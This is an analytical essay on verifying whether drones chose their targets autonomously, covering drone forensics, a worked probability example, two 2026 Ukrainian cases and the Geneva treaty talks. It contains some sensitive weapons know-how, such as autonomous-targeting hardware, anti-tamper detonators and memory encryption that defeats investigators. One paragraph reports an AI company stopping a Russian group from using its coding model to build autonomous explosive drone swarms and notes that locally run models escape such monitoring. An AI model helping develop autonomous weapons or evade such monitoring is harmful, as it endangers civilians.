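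A drone's stored data might show how it was used. In *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, Mantas and Patsakis (2021) reviewed where drones keep their records. The flight controller logs the route and may still hold a mission loaded before take-off, which would point to a preset attack. More sophisticated drones have a second onboard computer that may keep mission scripts and traces of what it sent to other devices. If the log showed an operator's command just before the dive, the operator probably controlled the attack. If it showed that the software classified several objects and the drone then dived at one with no command in between, the software probably selected the target. The simplest radio-controlled drones store nothing useful, but a drone that basic almost certainly had a pilot.

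The operator's tablet or ground station holds most of the flight data, according to Mantas and Patsakis, and can link a flight to a person. In a war, the defender usually has only the wreck, while the attacker has the tablet or ground station.

### How the evidence can fail

Investigators can destroy a log by trying to read it. Mantas and Patsakis cite research on a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom III, in which switching it on erased the log of the previous flight. In its *Framework for Responding to a Drone Incident* (2020), INTERPOL therefore tells examiners to shield a drone from outside signals before powering it up. A shielded room works best, but aluminium foil over the antennas is a cheap substitute. Examiners then copy the data, trying the least destructive method first. They may use a USB cable or connect to test points on the circuit board, though the latter can permanently disable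 some drones. Removing the memory chip is the last resort. INTERPOL also recommends extracting and analysing the data with two different tools, since a drone has no screen to check the results on.

Data successfully copied from a drone may still be unreliable. Mantas and Patsakis point out that most drones do not authenticate commands cryptographically, so investigators cannot prove from a log who sent a command, and somebody could forge the log. The drone's records may also contradict those of the ground station. If the memory is encrypted, investigators may have to exploit a security flaw to read it, which can alter the data. A court might then reject the evidence, and an accused government could easily dispute it.

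Kallenborn admits that forensics is unlikely to be a "panacea". Investigators often have reference copies of the software in commercial drones but not in military ones, which may also have strong encryption or self-destruct to protect secret information. He still expects forensics to provide useful clues, especially when combined with other information, and hopes that checks after an attack would deter the most egregious uses, even if not all of them.

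Recovered drones are also a skewed sample. A drone that works as intended blows itself up, so the best-preserved wrecks come from drones that crashed, ran out of power or were shot down by air defences. Many of these never attacked anything. They can show that a type of drone is able to select targets, but not what happened in a strike that killed someone.

Forensic practice has improved since 2021, when Mantas and Patsakis found that none of the established standards for digital evidence covered drones. *Best Practices for Drone Forensics* (2024), from SWGDE, a US-based working group on digital evidence, partly fills that gap. Parmar and Chaudhary tested the method in *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* (2026) on an ordinary commercial drone and still described varied hardware, proprietary formats, encryption and volatile storage as serious technical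 challenges.

Most of this work comes from criminal investigation, where the police want to know who flew a drone, where it went and what it carried. Kallenborn calls for research into whether a given weapon "can operate autonomously". That would be progress, but it wouldn't show how the weapon was used, which is what his argument is about. To check that, researchers would have to run the same drone with and without autonomy and learn which traces differ and which of those survive an explosion.

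### Combining two findings

Two weak findings can together provide stronger evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators recover a drone after an attack. Before examining it, they think it 80 per cent likely that the attack was operator-controlled, 15 per cent that it was preset and 5 per cent that it was software-selected. They then find that the drone has no means of receiving commands (finding A) and that it carries target-recognition software (finding B).

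| | Operator-controlled | Preset | Software-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the examination | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of finding A in such an attack | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of finding B in such an attack | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| Probability after A alone | 7% | 69% | 23% |
| Probability after B alone | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| Probability after both | 8% | 13% | 79% |

Each figure for A is the starting probability of a kind of attack multiplied by the chance of A in that kind of attack. The figures are 0.008 for operator control, 0.075 for a preset attack and 0.025 for software selection, which add up to 0.108. Software selection makes up about 23 per cent of that total. The figures for B are calculated in the same way. Each figure for A and B together is the starting probability multiplied by both chances, which is correct only if A and B are independent within each kind of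 attack.

Each finding counts strongly against only one of the two alternatives to software selection. Finding A is 50 times as likely in a software-selected attack as in an operator-controlled one, so it nearly rules out operator control. But it is equally likely in a preset attack, which therefore remains three times as probable as software selection. Finding B is 19 times as likely in a software-selected attack as in a preset one, but only about three times as likely as in an operator-controlled one, because many piloted drones carry recognition software. That is too little to overcome the starting ratio of sixteen to one in favor of operator control.

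The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two findings are independent. A manufacturer that leaves out the receiver because of jamming may add a camera and a computer for navigation that come with recognition software. If 30 per cent of preset drones without a receiver carried such software, instead of 5 per cent, the probability of software selection given both findings would be only 49 per cent.

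The starting probabilities matter as much, and they depend on evidence such as doctrine and intercepted orders. Suppose the attacker's rules and training led investigators to start software selection at 1 per cent and operator control at 84 per cent. The original chances for A and B would then bring software selection to about 43 per cent. An intercepted order to use the autonomous mode would raise that figure. Real investigators would also have to estimate the chances in the table, and for most military drones nobody outside the armed forces and the manufacturer has the data to do so.

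## The attacks in Ukraine disclosed in 2026 and the Geneva treaty talks

Two attacks in Ukraine that became public in the summer of 2026 are test cases for Kallenborn's question. A Ukrainian drone maker disclosed the first about two years after it happened. Ukrainian investigators reconstructed the second by taking Russian drones apart, and the press reported their findings within seven weeks.

### The test near Bakhmut

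On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had found and killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies the source as the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Once in "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without anyone's approval. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that at least two soldiers died. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, also reports a destroyed truck.

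If the story is true, these drones were autonomous weapons. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that everything the drones found in a particular area would be dead. After people chose the area and the launch time, software made all the remaining decisions.

Almost all the evidence for the test comes from Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it and, according to Small Wars Journal, probably won't. Tom's Hardware and AVBrief both draw on his interview with New Scientist, so they are not independent sources. Kokhanovskyy said the drones sent back no video, so the death toll must have come from some other source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone overhead or soldiers who reached the spot later. Footage from a second drone would be good evidence of the time, the place and the deaths, but not of how the targets were chosen.

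His motives give reasons both to doubt and to believe his account. He had products to promote, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that need a person only at the last step. But the story was awkward for his government, which officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement and has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. He also said his company had not repeated the trial, which does not help sell its products.

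Some indirect support came later in the summer, when Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine's forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. His statement makes it easier to believe that Ukraine would run such a test, but it concerns a different place and a later year.

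The Russian army had the best chance of noticing at the time that the drones were autonomous, since it had the bodies and whatever was left of the drones. But if the drones could switch off their radio link, they must have carried a receiver, and finding one in the wreckage would have suggested a pilot. Russian radio operators might have noticed ten links going silent, but jamming can also cause that, as can terminal guidance in the last seconds of an ordinary attack.

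The Bakhmut test is therefore close to Kallenborn's hardest case, a single use of a drone with two modes in the middle of a battle. It became public because an insider chose to talk, and one manufacturer's disclosure doesn't show how many other tests have stayed secret.

### The strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station

Ukrainian specialists knew what to look for before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who was advising the defence minister, described a Russian Molniya drone that had no control antenna and had attacked a Ukrainian site. The Molniya is a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reported that this one carried only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov had already seen the same setup in another Russian drone, the V2U, and he asked Ukrainians to tell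 him or their commanders about similar finds. He later said that AI-driven V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

On 6 July a group of about six Molniya drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia. One was heading for a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

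The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings on 24 August. According to these findings, operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picked the final target during the approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Investigators may have missed earlier cases, and the attacks in Kharkiv suggest that Russia had been using similar software for weeks.

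### What the wreckage shows

The drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator, which is strong evidence that nobody steered them by radio. Some failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so a blast had not torn their antennas off. Ukrainian air-defence officials also detected no radio traffic from the group. That alone would have been weaker evidence, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, although its pilot would then have no images from it to steer by.

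Neither finding rules out control by optical fibre, and Russia has drones controlled that way. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Beskrestnov said in September 2025 that Russian forces were finishing tests of fibre-optic Molniyas with a range of up to 20 kilometres. Three days after the Zaporizhzhia strike, 24 Канал's *Росіяни тестують аналог "Молнії" на оптоволокні з дальністю до 50 кілометрів* (2026) reported his finding that Russia was testing a similar drone with a range of up to 50 kilometres.

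The drones of 6 July are unlikely to have been controlled by fibre-optic cable, but the published findings do not rule it out. A cable-guided drone carries a spool of fibre and a device that turns light into electrical signals, which an investigator with an intact wreck could hardly miss. Beskrestnov described the earlier Molniya as having only a camera and a computer, which excludes both parts. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that anyone checked the drones of 6 July for them. However, those drones stored pictures of the terrain for navigation, and an operator with a clear live view would have little use for such pictures.

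The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module for robotics and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The stored terrain images show that the drones used the computer partly to navigate. By comparing the images with its camera view, a drone could stay on its programmed course without satellite signals. A preset attack on the petrol station's coordinates would have needed the same images and the same computer, so the computer's presence alone does not show that software chose a target.

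The most important find was the code, which investigators said showed the categories of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only had to reach fixed coordinates would not need such a list, so the code is strong evidence against a preset attack. The missing antenna is evidence against a pilot. As in the worked example above, the two Zaporizhzhia findings together make software selection the most likely explanation, though neither would be enough alone.

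But the code shows only what the drone was built to do, and the drone hit a wall. In The Insider's account, it picked out a propane tank and then failed to steer round the building. It may instead have crashed while still following its programmed route, before the software had selected anything. The bodies and the damage would be the same in either case. A log of when the software recognised a tank and changed course would show which happened, but neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that investigators found such a log. The evidence that Russia sent a drone able to select its own target is therefore stronger than the evidence that the software had selected one by the time three people died.

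### Who examined the drones

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They were experienced and had the drones, but they were investigating an enemy, and Ukraine had reason to publicise both a Russian killing of civilians and the presence of American chips in Russian weapons.

Outsiders confirmed part of the story. Ukrainian officials showed reporters from The New York Times the wreckage of two of the AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module in each. Nvidia identified the modules from the photographs as the Jetson Orin. The company denied selling them in Russia but said they were widely available from resellers. Its identification is credible because it had no wish to find its product there. But the identification doesn't show what software the drones ran, and neither Meduza nor The Insider names anyone outside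 Ukraine who read the code.

The two drones that the reporters saw also did not include the one that caused the fatal explosion, and Meduza points out that its wreckage does not appear in the article. Officials said that its computer, too, was unencrypted, and drones launched together in one attack probably ran similar software. Still, outsiders have to rely on the investigators' word that the readable code is linked to the fatal explosion. Ukraine could have strengthened the case considerably by giving a foreign laboratory a copy of the module's memory, with little downside unless it wanted to hide from Russia how much it had learned.

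Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any Russian comment on the strike. On 1 July, five days before the strike, Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) praised the Molniya without an antenna as a sign of progress in the Russian arms industry. Russia's digital ministry helps to fund Life.ru, but the article does not confirm Beskrestnov's description, because it repeated what he had said.

In September, the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group from using its model Claude to develop a fully autonomous swarm of explosive drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The group had used Anthropic's coding tool to write and test the software. Kallenborn thought the making of autonomous weapons was hard to monitor, but in this case the supplier of a programming tool noticed it. This kind of monitoring doesn't work when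 developers run a model on their own computers, because no outside company can see their work. It also shows what people were trying to build, not how any drone attacked.

### Was the Molniya an autonomous weapon?

People chose the petrol station. If that was the target, the software only refined the aim, much as terminal guidance does, but if the target was the tank, the software selected it.

The second description fits better. With ordinary terminal guidance, a person has seen the particular object before the software locks on to it. The Molniya's operators had not necessarily seen a propane tank. Their software was trained to recognize propane tanks in general and had to find one at the scene, and the code listed more than one category of object that it could attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". If Ukraine's reconstruction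 is right, the attack was software-selected and the drone was an autonomous weapon, though one with much less freedom than the quadcopters near Bakhmut.

A government could dispute this by pointing to the coordinates it had entered. The outcome would depend on how large an area the software may search and how many kinds of object it may attack. The readable code would help settle the second point. A treaty that defined selection only as choosing a general location would exclude the Molniya.

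Castellanos-Jankiewicz also asks who intended the three deaths. He argues that criminal law, which requires intent, will rarely hold a commander liable when a weapon kills unforeseeably and with no one watching. His concern is justified for a drone that roams over a large area, but it is less persuasive here. Someone sent explosive drones at a petrol station next to an apartment building, and a court could examine that decision without knowing whether the software had picked a tank. Autonomy matters more to the crash itself, because a pilot with a camera might have seen the building and turned the drone away.

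### If the code had been unreadable

If the Russian developers had encrypted the computer, investigators would still have had a drone with a camera and a powerful processor but no antenna, and radio operators would have noticed the group's silence. But this evidence would also fit a preset attack by a drone that navigates by sight to avoid jamming. The terrain images that show how the drone navigated would have been unreadable too. Ukraine could have said that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but it would have had no direct evidence of what the drone was looking for.

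If every drone had exploded as intended, it would have been hard to establish from the fragments even that the antenna was missing. The remaining evidence would have been the radio silence, which a preset attack or a fibre-optic cable could also explain, and the earlier finds from May and June. Those finds would have made it plausible that software selected the targets in this strike, but would not have shown that it did.

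Russia was already trying to keep investigators out of its drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported three days after the strike that an AI-equipped Molniya brought down by Ukraine had a separate circuit that would detonate it when someone opened the top cover. Strangely, engineers who fitted a booby trap left the memory unencrypted, perhaps because they relied on the trap or had not yet added encryption to an experimental weapon. Encrypting a computer's storage is routine, so investigators may not find readable code in later versions. The Zaporizhzhia findings show that Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in calling it impossible to verify what such drones saw or targeted when jamming cuts them off. But those findings depended on duds and unencrypted memory, and Russia can easily add encryption.

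### The Review Conference in Geneva

In November 2026, less than three months after the findings appeared, the parties to the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a draft mandate for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) notes that seven countries from different regions had wanted to finish in 2027. He also sees the 163 votes for a UN resolution on 29 October as evidence of broad support for international controls.

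A clear majority of states at the conference also backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted a one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign gave its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the week.

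Løvold describes how the text then shrank. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. The text listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another passage said that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only where necessary. On Friday the majority offered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.

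At about two on Saturday morning, the text was a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

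The details of the American role are less clear. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text and that both got the process they wanted, in which either can veto binding rules, though he attributes the final objections to Russia alone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from both countries for the weakened result.

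### Verification in the talks

Verification seems to have played little part in this dispute. In his account of the week, Løvold describes arguments over whether to negotiate, what to call the result and whether it could contain prohibitions. He reports no proposal for checking compliance and no state that cited the difficulty of checking as its reason for opposing a treaty. Governments that oppose any binding rule have no need to argue about how to check one, and Small Wars Journal attributes the resistance of the United States, China and Russia to a simpler motive, the wish to preserve their flexibility and military edge.

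The conference also received a report by the government experts who had been discussing possible rules. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls it a good start. It covers human control before and during the use of a weapon, but he thinks it fails to close the enforcement gap for weapons that operate where nobody can observe them. He argues that once jamming cuts the link to a weapon, only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability. He also objects that the report gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. He does not mention any duty to keep records of attacks or to let outsiders investigate them, though the report may still include one.

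Such a duty would address the weaknesses of both cases. A sealed record from the Ukrainian unit could have corroborated or refuted Kokhanovskyy's story, and a record of the Molniya's programming would have shown whether its operators entered coordinates, a list of objects or both. The mandate does not exclude such a clause, because it hardly specifies the instrument's contents. However, Russia could block the clause by itself under the consensus rule.
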